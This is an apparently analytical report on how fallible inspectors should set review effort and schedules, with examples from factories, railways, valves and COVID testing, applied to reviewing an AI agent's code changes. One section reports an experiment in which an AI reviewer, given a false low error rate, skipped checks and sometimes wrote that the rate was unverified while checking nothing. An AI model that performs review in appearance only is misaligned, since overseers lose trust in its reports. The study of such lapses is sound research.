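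Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems*, modeled a production line in which the manager decides where to put inspection stations. Under certain conditions, inspectors' error rates significantly affected both the cost per good unit that the customer accepts and the best number and placement of stations. Franceschini and colleagues, citing this work, list cheap inspection, expensive repairs, high penalties and frequent defects among the circumstances in which errors matter most.

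Reviewer errors can raise or lower the best number of stations. When E is $2,000, a perfect reviewer is worth the cost but one who finds only half of the defects is not, so the best number falls from one to zero. When E is $10,000, one perfect reviewer is enough. If reviewers instead find 60% of defects and miss them independently, the best number rises to two, because a second review of everything gains about $25 per change while a third loses about $4.

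Ballou and Pazer also let inspectors' performance vary at random, and found that this variation hardly mattered. The break-even formula suggests why, since the value of a review is linear in d. A reviewer who finds 40% of defects on half her days and 80% on the other half is therefore worth the same on average as one who always finds 60%. This would not hold if her bad days were also the days with the most defects.

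*Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) describes work with a Hewlett-Packard factory that put every board through three stages of tests. Its managers estimated that inspection made up about half of manufacturing cost and suspected they were testing too much. About 55% of the components that failed the first test were good. For some components, the measurement error was larger than the real variation between parts, so the test could not separate good parts from bad ones. Chevalier and Wein concluded that the factory should drop the test for those components or find a better one.

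They then calculated which stages were worth keeping for three types of board. The best plan dropped the second stage for one type, the first for another, and both the first and third for the last. In their model, this cut inspection cost, including repairs and escaped defects, by an estimated 20%, 6.5% and 23% respectively. For these estimates, Chevalier and Wein had to extrapolate how often each test would miss defects if the factory skipped an earlier one. *Economic optimization in a fixed sequence of unreliable inspections* (2003) gives a general algorithm for the same choice, but using it requires the cost and both error rates of every inspection.

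### Choosing how long to look

All of these calculations treat d as fixed, but a reviewer can usually find more defects by looking longer. Lijo models this with the exponential search law, which Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy:

d = 1 − exp(−V/k)

V is the minutes spent looking, and k is the mean time to find a defect that is there. The law describes someone who searches steadily with no clue to where the defect is, and so finds the same fraction of the remaining defects each minute. This searcher finds 63% of the defects in k minutes and 86% in twice that time. If the reviewer in the example finds 60% in 20 minutes, her k is about 22 minutes.

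She should keep looking as long as another minute saves more than it costs. After V minutes, the chance that the change contains a defect she hasn't found is p exp(−V/k), and the next minute finds it with probability 1/k. If E is in minutes of her time, that minute is worth p exp(−V/k) E/k, and she should stop when this falls to 1. At that point

p exp(−V/k) = k/E

The left side is the escape rate. The right side doesn't contain p, so a reviewer who chooses her time well lets defects through at the same rate however good or bad the AI is. Call this rate p†. The best checking time is

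V = k ln(p/p†)

as long as p is above p†, and zero otherwise. In the example E is 2,000 minutes and p† is about 1.1%. For 1,000 changes a month, leaving false alarms aside, the results are:

| Defect rate | Minutes per change | Defects found | Defects escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 89 | 11 |
| 4% | 28 | 29 | 11 |
| 2% | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

As the agent's defect rate falls from 10% to 2%, the company saves 35 minutes of reviewing per change, but its users see no improvement. The number of defects that reach them starts to fall only once the agent is good enough that the reviewer stops checking. At the current rate of 2%, she should spend 13 minutes on a change instead of 20. She would find fewer defects, but each review would be worth about $5 instead of $4.

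Fewer defects would escape if the work were easier to check. If the agent supplied evidence that halved k, the reviewer would spend 14 minutes per change and let through about 5 defects a month instead of 11. Longer checking is also justified when escapes do more damage. In Lijo's own example, k is 5 minutes and an escape loses 590 minutes more than a repair does, so p† is about 0.85%. A company would need to check 352 drafts and find no defects to show with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below that, assuming its checkers miss nothing.

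The constant escape rate depends heavily on the search law. Lijo found that the rate drifts when the chance of finding a defect changes during the search. If the reviewer stops at the first defect instead of reading for a set time, the rate varies a little, and slightly more defects escape when the AI is better. A bigger problem is that the law implies she would find any defect if she looked long enough. Suppose she cannot recognize 20% of defects however long she looks. The escape rate is then p† plus a fifth of p, and improving the agent so that p falls from 10% to 2% cuts escapes from about 31 a month to 15. Since reviewers probably have such blind spots, a better AI should usually make the work somewhat cleaner as well as faster.

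### The cost of trusting an AI too much

A reviewer decides how long to check each change based on what she thinks the defect rate is. Suppose the true rate is 4% but she thinks it is 2%. She spends 13 minutes on each change instead of 28 and misses 22 defects a month instead of 11. The company saves 15 minutes of reviewing per change but loses about 22 minutes to the additional missed defects, a net loss of nearly 7 minutes per change.

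In general, if she believes the rate is m times lower than it is and still checks something, escapes rise by a factor of m and the net loss per item is

k (m − 1 − ln m)

Overestimating the AI's reliability tenfold loses 6.7k, while underestimating it tenfold loses only 1.4k, because extra checking wastes time but also catches some defects. In Lijo's example, where k is 5 minutes, the overconfident reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per task but actually loses 33.5, and a company that records only review time would see an improvement.

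These formulas assume the exponential law, but Lijo proves that the direction of the effect is the same for any relationship between time and detection. A reviewer who expects fewer defects spends the same time or less looking, and lets through as many defects or more. The consultants who used GPT-4 were faster and more often wrong, which would fit overconfidence. Lijo notes that they may also have judged correctly that they had little at stake in an experiment.

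### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people, so the results don't directly show how human reviewers would behave. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs with nine figures from companies' financial statements, and Lijo put one wrong figure into some of them. Another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the drafts with a tool that showed one line of one statement at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of drafts were defective.

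When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. But in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, rather than increasing them gradually as the formula predicts. At an error rate of 2% it usually checked nothing, at 5% it checked everything about half the time, and from 10% upward it always checked everything. Partial checks would have been slightly better near the break-even point, since a single lookup caught 32% of the wrong figures. The experiment could not show whether the escape rate stays constant, because a full check of nine lookups found every error.

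Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% were. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Using the stated time values, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of harm. The reviewer could still recognize errors, since it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed one. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with that instruction, it wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

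The reviewer's instructions included the costs, so its all-or-nothing behavior may mostly show that it can do the arithmetic. But companies can give their AI reviewers the same kind of instructions, and an outdated error rate in those instructions could do the same damage.

The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence if the briefs are independent. In a separate comparison, the reviewer checked every line of 20 of the model's drafts, without being told the model's record, and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet alone write the briefs, and took 3.2 times as long. At the experiment's prices, the company could have skipped the review.

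## How often to inspect when a missed defect stays in place

For persistent defects, which a later inspection can still find, a company has to choose the inspection interval, T, as well as whether to inspect at all. Over a wide range of miss rates, inspecting more often is the right response to an unreliable inspector. But if a defect causes a failure after some time, an inspector can be so unreliable that the cheapest number of inspections falls again, eventually to zero.

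The calculations here assume independent misses. If reviewers tend to miss the same defects again, extra inspections achieve less than these figures suggest.

### How long a defect stays undetected

Suppose inspections take place at regular intervals of T and a defect can appear at any moment. The next inspection then comes T/2 later on average. It takes 1/d inspections on average to find the defect, so a further 1/d − 1 intervals pass after that first inspection. The mean time to detection is

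T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

With monthly inspections, a perfect inspector finds a defect after half a month on average. An inspector with d = 0.6 takes 1.17 months, and one with d = 0.2 takes 4.5 months. Some defects last much longer than the average, and when d = 0.2, about half of all defects survive three inspections.

The formula also lets us compare inspecting more often with inspecting better. Halving the interval halves the time to detection. To get the same improvement without changing the interval, the inspector with d = 0.6 would have to raise d to 0.92.

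### The cheapest interval

More frequent inspections cost more but leave defects in place for less time. Let r now be the cost of one inspection of the whole system, λ the number of defects that appear each month, and h the harm that a defect does per month until somebody finds it. The average monthly cost is

r/T + λ h T(1/d − 1/2)

The first term falls as T rises and the second grows, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

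T* = √[ r / (λ h (1/d − 1/2)) ]

Dividing this by the best interval for a perfect inspector leaves √(d/(2 − d)), which doesn't depend on any of the costs.

| Detection probability | Best interval, relative to a perfect inspector's | Extra cost of keeping the perfect inspector's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 67% |
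| 0.1 | 0.23 | 129% |

Suppose the company in the running example releases the agent's changes without review, so that 20 defects a month enter the software, and the reviewer inspects the whole system from time to time. Each inspection takes her about 33 hours and costs $2,000, and each defect costs $200 a month while it remains. If she found every defect, she should inspect once a month, and the total cost would be $4,000 a month. With d at 0.6, she should inspect about every 20 days, and the total rises to $6,110 a month. If she still inspects only once a month, the total is $6,667.

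So a company that ignores a moderate miss rate when it sets the interval loses fairly little. Most of the additional cost comes from the misses themselves, and a better interval would recover only part of it. But when d is 0.1 or 0.2, the choice of interval matters a great deal.

In this model, a worse inspector should always inspect more often, however bad she is. This follows from the assumption that a defect keeps doing harm at the same rate until somebody finds it. An inspection is therefore useful however late it comes, and a defect that nobody finds does harm forever.

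### Defects that cause a failure after a fixed time

Now suppose each defect does no harm during a delay time of one month and then causes a failure that costs $2,000. If the reviewer makes k equally spaced inspections in each delay time, there are exactly k chances to catch each defect before it causes a failure, no matter when it appears. A share (1 − d)^k of the defects gets past all k inspections.

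Let A be the expected failure cost over one delay time without inspection, divided by the cost of one inspection. Here the 20 defects would cost $40,000 and an inspection costs $2,000, so A is 20. Measured in inspections, the total cost per delay time is

k + A(1 − d)^k

After k inspections, adding another reduces the expected failure cost by A d (1 − d)^k. It pays for itself while

A d (1 − d)^k > 1

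For A = 20, this gives the following schedules:

| Detection probability | Best number of inspections per delay time | Defects that escape | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1% | $4,400 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6% | $8,560 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6% | $10,500 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 21% | $22,400 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 48% | $33,100 |
| 0.06 | 3 | 83% | $39,200 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 100% | $40,000 |

As d falls, the best frequency rises, levels off and then drops to zero. The expression A d (1 − d)^k shows why. A lower d leaves more defects for the next inspection to find, which raises (1 − d)^k, but that inspection also finds a smaller share of them, which lowers A d. When d is high, the change in (1 − d)^k matters more. A second inspection is wasted after a perfect inspector, but an inspector who finds half the defects leaves enough to make three more inspections worthwhile. When d is between 9% and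 21%, the two effects roughly cancel and the best number stays at seven. Below that, each inspection finds so little that fewer are worthwhile. At a d of 1/A, or 5%, even the first inspection only breaks even, as in the calculation for a single review.

The best number of inspections per delay time peaks at roughly A divided by 2.7. If failures were five times as expensive, so that A was 100, the peak would be about 37, and inspection would still be worthwhile at any d above 1%.

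A manager who assumed perfect inspection would schedule one inspection a month. If d were actually 60%, this would cost $18,000 a month, more than twice the cost of the best schedule. At the bottom of the table, a manager can instead inspect too often. If the manager believes d is 10% and pays for seven inspections, but d is really 4%, the company spends about $4,000 a month more than it would by not inspecting.

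Delay times usually vary, and some defects cause a failure before any inspection takes place. If delay times follow an exponential distribution with the same average of one month, even a perfect inspector should inspect three times a month, and 15% of defects still escape. The best number of inspections per month rises to four when d is 0.6 and five when it is 0.2, then falls to four at 0.1 and zero at 0.05. The rise is smaller than with a fixed delay time, but inspection stops being worthwhile at the same value of d.

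### Schedules that change over time

Equal intervals are best only if defects appear at a steady rate. In the formula for T*, the best inspection frequency is proportional to the square root of λ, so a company should inspect twice as often when defects appear four times as fast. Papazyan (1986), in *Evaluation of Inspection Policies and Processes for Deteriorating Systems*, reports that Kirch and Klein found a similar rule for medical examinations. The average delay in finding a disease is shortest when the frequency of examinations is roughly proportional to the square root of the disease's incidence at the patient's age. For breast cancer, the resulting schedule needed only 2% to 3% fewer examinations than a regular one with the same delay, which suggests that regular intervals are often good enough. An agent's defect rate may change more abruptly than a patient's risk of cancer, for example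 after a model update, and varying the schedule would then probably help more.

Parmigiani (1996), in *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections*, found an exact solution for scheduling tests that take time and can miss a failure. The solution balances the cost of inspections against the cost of undetected failure and allows any distribution of failure times. It uses dynamic programming, which finds the best decision at each point from the value of the situations it can lead to.

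Özekici and Pliska (1991), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, used the same method for a system that deteriorates toward a catastrophic failure, with tests that can miss the deterioration or raise false alarms. When a test correctly detects deterioration, a corrective action reduces the chance of failure but may not eliminate it. The model includes the costs of inspections, false alarms, the corrective action and failure. They had medical screening in mind, and applied the model to breast cancer and to postoperative periumbilical pruritis, an itch around the navel. An earlier model by Milioni and Pliska (1988), in *Optimal inspection under semi‐markovian deterioration*, allowed for false alarms but not misses.

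These cost models require a price for the failure. Papazyan doubts that anyone can compare the cost of a death or a similar catastrophe with that of an inspection, and instead considers schedules that maximize the probability of detecting the defect before failure. A company with a fixed inspection budget could do the same, though it would still have to choose the size of that budget.

Sometimes the inspector also gets information between inspections. *A Quickest Detection Problem with False Negatives* (De Angelis, Garg and Zhou, 2022) models an inspector who continuously watches a noisy signal, such as a patient's temperature, whose trend changes when a fault appears. She can inspect at any time, but each inspection misses an existing fault with a known probability. She aims to minimize the number of inspections plus a penalty for the delay in detection. She should inspect when the probability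 of a fault, given everything she has seen, reaches a threshold. If the inspection finds nothing, this probability falls, but not to zero, and she goes back to watching the signal.

For software, the signal might be the number of errors in a log. Suppose a rise in errors leads the reviewer to put the probability of a defect at 50%. If d is 0.6 and she inspects and finds nothing, the probability falls only to 29%. She needs four clean inspections to bring it below 5%. A perfect inspector would need only one, so a company that closes the matter after one clean inspection is acting as if d were 1.

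### Inspection alongside scheduled replacement

Engineers can often replace parts on a schedule, whatever their condition, instead of inspecting them. Replacement removes defects without anyone having to find them, so it becomes more attractive when inspectors miss many.

Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade (2019), in *Imperfect Inspection of a System With Unrevealed Failure*, studied an isolation valve in a network that carries a dangerous product. The valve normally stays open, and workers shut it only to contain a leak, so it can fail unnoticed. They test it by shutting it and measuring how much still flows through. The valve can be good, defective but still usable, or failed. In the main example, the test misses a defective valve 20% of the time and a failed one 10% of the time, and it wrongly rejects a good valve 10% of the time. Replacing the valve costs $2,000, a test costs $100, and a failed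 valve costs an expected $10,000 a year. Defects typically take around 10 years to appear, and failure follows after another year on average.

More misses made the best inspection interval shorter when only inspection could trigger a replacement, as in the formula for T*. When the operator could also replace the valve at a fixed age, more misses made it best to test less often and replace the valve earlier. Under the cheapest policy in the main example, the operator replaced the valve after about 6.4 years unless a test had led to an earlier replacement. Replacing by age without testing cost 7.5% more than this policy, and testing without a replacement age cost 9% more. Testing errors added 26% to the cost of the best policy, and removing the false alarms would have saved more than removing either kind of miss.

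Berrade, Scarf and colleagues (2013), in *Imperfect inspection and replacement of a system with a defective state*, found that the best policy can be not to inspect at all. Their example is motor contactors, the switches that supply power to a train's motors. When one fails, the whole motor car loses power. On the 30 trains in the study, staff checked the contactors every 25 days of operation and serviced or replaced those that looked overheated.

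The records contained 392 apparent defects. Their timing suggested that about 13% of the contactors were weak, typically becoming defective after about 150 days, while the rest took about 600. A part can be weak because of poor manufacture or because somebody installed it badly. The model takes the cost of a replacement as 1, an inspection as 0.1 and a failure as 5, with an average delay time of 40 days. The railway inspects at regular intervals, replaces any contactor that the inspector flags, and replaces the others at a fixed age. The cheapest schedules include these:

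| Weak parts | Cost of a failure | Misses | False alarms | Inspect every | Replace at | Cost per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 176 days | 352 days | 0.658 |
| 13% | 5 | 20% | 20% | 181 days | 362 days | 0.696 |
| 13% | 5 | 40% | 20% | never | 383 days | 0.702 |
| 25% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 57 days | 513 days | 0.749 |
| 25% | 5 | 20% | 20% | 161 days | 483 days | 0.820 |
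| 13% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 42 days | 378 days | 0.919 |
| 13% | 10 | 20% | 20% | never | 137 days | 1.034 |

"Never" means that the railway does not inspect before the scheduled replacement. When failures cost 10, a railway with perfect inspectors should check every 42 days. If its inspectors make each error 20% of the time, it should stop inspecting and replace every contactor after 137 days, before most of the weak ones have become defective. Higher stakes favor replacement here because it works whether or not an inspector notices a defect, although they are usually a reason to inspect more.

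At a failure cost of 5, inspection already stops being worthwhile at a miss rate of 40%, which is the reviewer's miss rate in the running example. But the costs in the second and third rows differ by less than 1%, so the railway would lose little by choosing either schedule. These results also don't show that the actual 25-day schedule was wrong, because Berrade and colleagues had very little information about delay times and chose the 40 days arbitrarily, and some of the recorded defects may have been false alarms.

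Some software measures resemble scheduled replacement, though few are exact equivalents. For example, a company can change its access keys every month, which limits the harm from a leaked key that no reviewer has noticed. The less likely reviewers are to find such a leak, the more reason the company has to spend money on changing its keys.

### How false alarms and bad repairs make frequent inspection backfire

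Berrade and colleagues warn that inspecting more often in response to errors can be counter-productive. A contactor that has run for 200 days without becoming defective has only about a 0.1% chance of being weak, because nearly all weak contactors would have become defective by then. An inspector with a 20% false alarm rate may still flag it as defective. The railway then replaces it with a new one, which has a 13% chance of being weak. A weak contactor will probably become defective within a few months, and the inspector may miss that defect. More frequent inspections find real defects sooner, but they also lead the railway to replace good contactors more often.

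When 25% of parts are weak, the schedule for a perfect inspector has the railway inspect contactors every 57 days and replace them after 513. If the inspector raised false alarms 20% of the time under this schedule, a contactor that stayed sound would be replaced after only about 250 days on average, and a quarter of the replacements would be weak.

Whether false alarms make the system less reliable depends on the quality of the replacement parts. When no parts are weak, false alarms improve reliability in the model because parts are replaced earlier, and the only drawback is the expense. With 13% weak parts, reliability hardly changed as false alarms became more common, unless the schedule changed too. In that example, the railway pays for unnecessary replacements and gains almost no reliability. Berrade, Cavalcante and Scarf, in *Maintenance scheduling of a protection system subject to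 imperfect inspection and replacement*, describe a worse case, in which false alarms cause good components to be systematically replaced by poor ones and the system is available less often.

That paper also compares two ways of responding to a flag, using the example of a safety device on a machine that fills drink cartons. If the drinks company calls in the machine's manufacturer, the manufacturer's engineers check whether the device has failed before replacing anything, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit but leaves the good component in place. If the company's own staff do the work, they replace the component without checking, so a false alarm can introduce a poor one.

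The same thing can happen when an AI agent responds to review comments by rewriting code. Let w be the chance that a rewrite introduces a new defect, whether or not the original code had one. In a batch with defect rate p, a review removes a share p d of defects from the items and introduces defects at a rate of w for each flag. The review reduces the number of defects only if

w < p d / (p d + (1 − p) a)

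The right side is the share of flags that are correct, which is 29% in the running example if the false alarm rate, a, is 3%. If more than 29% of the rewrites introduce a defect, the review does more harm than good, even ignoring its cost.

Repeated reviews make this condition harder to meet, because each round leaves fewer real defects to find while reviewers keep raising false alarms on sound changes. Suppose that 10% of rewrites introduce a defect, and that false alarms are independent from one review to the next. The 20 defects in the running example fall to about 12 after one review, 8.5 after two and 7 after three. With further reviews, the number levels off at about 5.5, where each review introduces as many defects as it removes. If every rewrite were correct, the first three reviews would leave 8, 3.2 and 1.3 defects.

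A company can largely avoid this by having somebody check a flag before the agent acts on it. Waiting to see whether the next inspection raises the same flag is usually a poor substitute. Cavalcante and colleagues tried replacing the valve only after two positive tests, which raised costs by 39% to 44% in the cases they describe, mainly because failed valves stayed in place longer. But they assumed no false alarms in that part of the study, so the second test had no errors to correct. They acknowledge that waiting might be justified if good valves sometimes failed the test.

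### Error rates that change as a defect develops

So far we have assumed that d is the same for a new defect as for one that is about to cause a failure. For physical defects this is often wrong, since a long crack is easier to see than a short one. Driessen, Peng and van Houtum (2017), in *Maintenance optimization under non-constant probabilities of imperfect inspections*, let both error rates change over time. They found that planning with constant rates raised costs by 19% on average, though they note that this figure depends on the parameters they chose.

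An earlier draft, *Constrained maintenance optimization under non-constant probabilities of imperfect inspections*, explains that the miss rate depends on how much of the delay time has passed because a defect in weak material grows faster than one in strong material. With one of the draft's settings, inspectors miss about 74% of defects that are 5% of the way to failure, 43% of those that are 10% of the way and 8% of those that are halfway. False alarms become more common as a part ages because some engineers judge it by its time in service instead of the measurement. In the draft's examples, which use data from the Dutch railways, the false alarm rate starts at 5% and rises to between 30% and 80% by the average age at which a defect appears.

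To make the comparison fair, the draft gives the simpler model the average error rates that inspectors would have under a given schedule. It finds the best schedule for those averages, recalculates the averages under that schedule, and repeats this until the schedule stops changing. It then calculates what that schedule would cost with the changing rates. The company knows the average rates in this comparison, so the loss comes from treating the rates as constant.

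Some software defects also become easier to find over time. A program that never deletes its temporary files may look fine in its first week and obviously wrong once the disk is nearly full. An early inspection has little chance of finding such a defect, so a company could save its effort for later inspections if it knows roughly how long the disk will take to fill. Other defects, such as a missing permission check, stay just as hard to spot until an attacker finds them. If the company used a single average d for both kinds, it would inspect for the first too early and might be overconfident about the second.

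### Frequent, less sensitive tests for infection

In several models from the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent testing could make up for a test that missed many infections. Such a test has low sensitivity, the medical term for d.

*Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* (2020) modeled a college with 5,000 students over an 80-day semester. Ten students were infected at the start, ten more caught the virus off campus each week, and each infected student would infect 2.5 others on average without intervention. With testing only for students with symptoms, the model projected 4,970 infections. The table compares some of the model's results for regular testing with the mean time to detection given by the formula T(1/d − 1/2).

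| Test every | Sensitivity | Mean time to detection | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70% | 6.5 days | 1,840 |
| 7 days | 90% | 4.3 days | 1,118 |
| 3 days | 70% | 2.8 days | 379 |
| 2 days | 70% | 1.9 days | 243 |
| 1 day | 70% | 0.9 days | 162 |
| 1 day | 90% | 0.6 days | 149 |

Testing every three days with the weaker test prevented far more infections than testing weekly with the better one. The formula ranks the six strategies in the same order as the model, although it leaves out how the disease spreads. The number of infections changes much faster than the time to detection, because an infected student who remains on campus infects others, who then infect more. With daily testing, students already leave campus soon after infection, so a better test prevents only 13 more cases.

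Several conditions made this possible, including a lower cost per test. According to *Quantification of the Tradeoff between Test Sensitivity and Test Frequency* (2021), the lower cost is essential because it pays for more frequent testing. In the delay-time model, cheaper inspections raise A, which lowers the detection probability below which inspection isn't worthwhile.

It also helps if the test mainly misses the least harmful cases. According to figures cited in the same paper, BinaxNOW, a rapid antigen test, detected 85.7% of infections in people who carried a lot of virus and could pass it on, but only 36.4% in people who carried little and might no longer be infectious. The test's average sensitivity across both groups would understate how well it prevents transmission. In the paper's own, simpler model, the test detects every infection above a certain viral load and none below it.

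Results must also come back quickly. *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19* (2024), a review, reports that Larremore and colleagues found that testing frequency and the speed of results matter more than sensitivity. If each result takes L days, the mean time to detection becomes T(1/d − 1/2) + L. With 70% sensitivity, testing every five days instead of every seven saves about 1.9 days, so a two-day backlog would cancel the gain. *SARS-CoV-2 screening* (2021) modeled this problem with data from a laboratory in Cambridge, England, which became overwhelmed when the interval between tests fell to five days. Keeping demand slightly below the laboratory's capacity prevented more transmission than exceeding it.

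False alarms must also be tolerable. The college's test wrongly flags 2% of uninfected students, so daily testing produces about 100 false alarms a day at first. That is a considerable burden, but the college can retest those students, and a false alarm doesn't make a healthy student more likely to be infected. But a false alarm in code review can lead to an unnecessary rewrite that introduces a defect into sound code.

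A nightly automated scan is cheap and gives quick results, so a company may reasonably use one that misses many defects, as long as somebody checks its flags. A 33-hour inspection by a person meets neither condition. Reviewers also don't necessarily find the most harmful defects more easily. The rapid test was most likely to find the infections that were most likely to spread, but a defect that quietly corrupts customer records can be harder to see than a misplaced button.

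## When repeated reviews miss the same defects

Two inspections that each find 90% of defects will together find 99% only if they are independent, so that the second misses just 10% of the 10% that the first missed. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* warns that repeated inspections often aren't independent. A defect that the first inspection missed may be one that this kind of inspection rarely finds, in which case the second will probably miss it too.

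### Defects that a reviewer never finds

Suppose the reviewer in the running example cannot recognize a quarter of the defects, perhaps because they break a business rule she doesn't know. In each review, she finds each of the other defects with probability 0.8. Her average d is still 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. After n reviews, a share 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2^n of the defects remains.

| Reviews | Defects remaining if a quarter are invisible | Defects remaining if misses are independent |
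|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 28% | 16% |
| 3 | 26% | 6% |
| 4 | 25% | 3% |

She misses five of the 20 defects each month no matter how many times she reviews the work. Her second review finds only 30% of the defects left by the first, instead of 60%.

Extra reviews are therefore worth less than in the earlier calculations. When an escape costs $10,000, a second review of every change gains about $1 per change instead of $25. In the example where each defect causes a failure after a month, the best number of inspections falls from three a month to two, and the monthly cost rises from $8,560 to $15,200.

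Clean reviews also provide less reassurance. Before any review, a change has a 2% chance of being defective. With the blind spot, no number of clean reviews can lower this chance below about 0.5%, whereas enough of them would bring it arbitrarily close to zero if the reviewer could eventually find every defect.

### When detection varies from defect to defect

Defects don't usually divide neatly into visible and invisible ones. In general, each defect has its own detection probability d, and it survives n reviews with probability (1 − d)^n. The share of all defects that survives is the average of (1 − d)^n. For two reviews, this average equals

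(1 − mean d)² + variance of d

The first term is the share of defects that would survive both reviews if the reviews were independent. In the example above, that share is 16%, and adding the variance of 0.12 gives 28%. Since a variance can't be negative, assuming independence never overstates how many defects survive two reviews by the same method, and it understates the number whenever some defects are harder to find than others.

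If d is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across defects, a share 1/(n + 1) of them survives n reviews. The average d is 0.5. If every defect had that d and reviews were independent, 6% would survive four reviews, but with the even spread 20% do. Reducing the share to 1% takes 99 reviews instead of seven. Here the share keeps falling toward zero, because nearly every defect has some chance of detection, but each review after the first few catches very few more defects.

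A company can't tell from a single round of reviews which of these cases it is in. The number of defects found in one round depends only on the average d, which can be the same whether all defects are moderately hard to find or some are easy and others impossible.

### Why similar reviewers fail together

A second reviewer helps only if she can find defects that the first one misses. The theory of when this happens came from an attempt to make software more reliable by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. Experiments showed that the versions often failed on the same inputs, although engineers had hoped they would fail independently.

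Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 explanation is that some inputs are harder to program for than others. In flight control software, for example, landing in wind shear is harder to handle than level flight in calm air. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never communicate. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different inputs difficult.

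Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied both models to the search for faults in a single program. Each method of checking has its own miss rate for each fault. The chance that methods A and B both miss a randomly chosen fault is

(mean miss rate of A) × (mean miss rate of B) + covariance of the two miss rates

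The covariance is positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both methods, as with two reviewers who work the same way and know the same things. The second reviewer then adds little more than the first would by looking again. If faults that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer faults than independence predicts.

To illustrate this, Littlewood and colleagues used an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test what the program did. They planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs, and 27 checkers and 36 testers looked for them. The share of people who missed a given fault ranged from 0% to 94%, and the two groups often had trouble with different faults. For example, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers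 missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs of checks would miss.

| Pair | Faults remaining | Faults remaining if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checks | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two tests | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One code check and one test | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Testers missed 48% of faults on average and checkers missed 43%, but a checker would still gain more from working with a tester than with another checker. To be as useful as the tester, a second checker would have to miss only 33% of faults, assuming that his miss rate fell by the same proportion for every fault.

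If two rounds of either method would leave the same share of faults, one round of each leaves fewer. But if one method is much better, repeating it can leave fewer faults than combining the two. For example, a test with a 10% chance of missing each fault in each round would leave 1% of faults after two rounds, but about 4% if a code check replaced the second round.

Littlewood and colleagues also describe a case where mixing methods does slightly worse than repeating one. Testers did well on faults that involved the labels for train routes, but checkers did badly. If these faults made up half of the total in a new program instead of a quarter, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that two tests would leave 19.2% of faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. But this calculation treats all faults in a class as equally hard to find, which they acknowledge makes repeating one method look better than it is.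 Using the miss rates for individual faults, two tests would leave about 23%, so the mixed pair would still do better.

A second programmer who reads the same lines an AI agent changed is like a second checker. Someone who runs the program with unusual inputs, without reading the code first, is more like the tester. The students were not professional engineers and there were few faults, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work.

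### When two people share a check

The students in the signalling experiment worked alone, so the figures for pairs are calculations. Real partners may also try less hard because someone else is checking, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people monitored an automated system for failures while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only the team's result to count cross-checked less and individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' detections combined, these pairs did no better than one person working alone. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

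Loafing and shared blind spots together can remove nearly all the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose the reviewer in the running example and a colleague each find 60% of the defects alone, but loafing cuts that by a quarter, to 45%, when they work as a pair. Together they would find 70% if their misses were independent, but only 63% if there were a quarter of the defects that neither could recognize.

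A person who checks after a machine may also become less attentive. Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment but missed five in the last quarter. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

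The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with a mouse, so the experimenters could record where they looked and for how long. The two groups searched almost the same area and took about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without fully taking in what they saw. A company that logs how long its reviewers spend on each change would not notice such a decline. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from only five defects and few students.

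The robot's help was still useful overall. In the last quarter it marked 19 of the 24 defects, so a student who kept its marks would end up with about 22, while a student working alone would mark about 19. Similarly, someone who reviews code after an automated reviewer may find fewer of the remaining defects than she would have found alone, even though the two together miss fewer defects overall.

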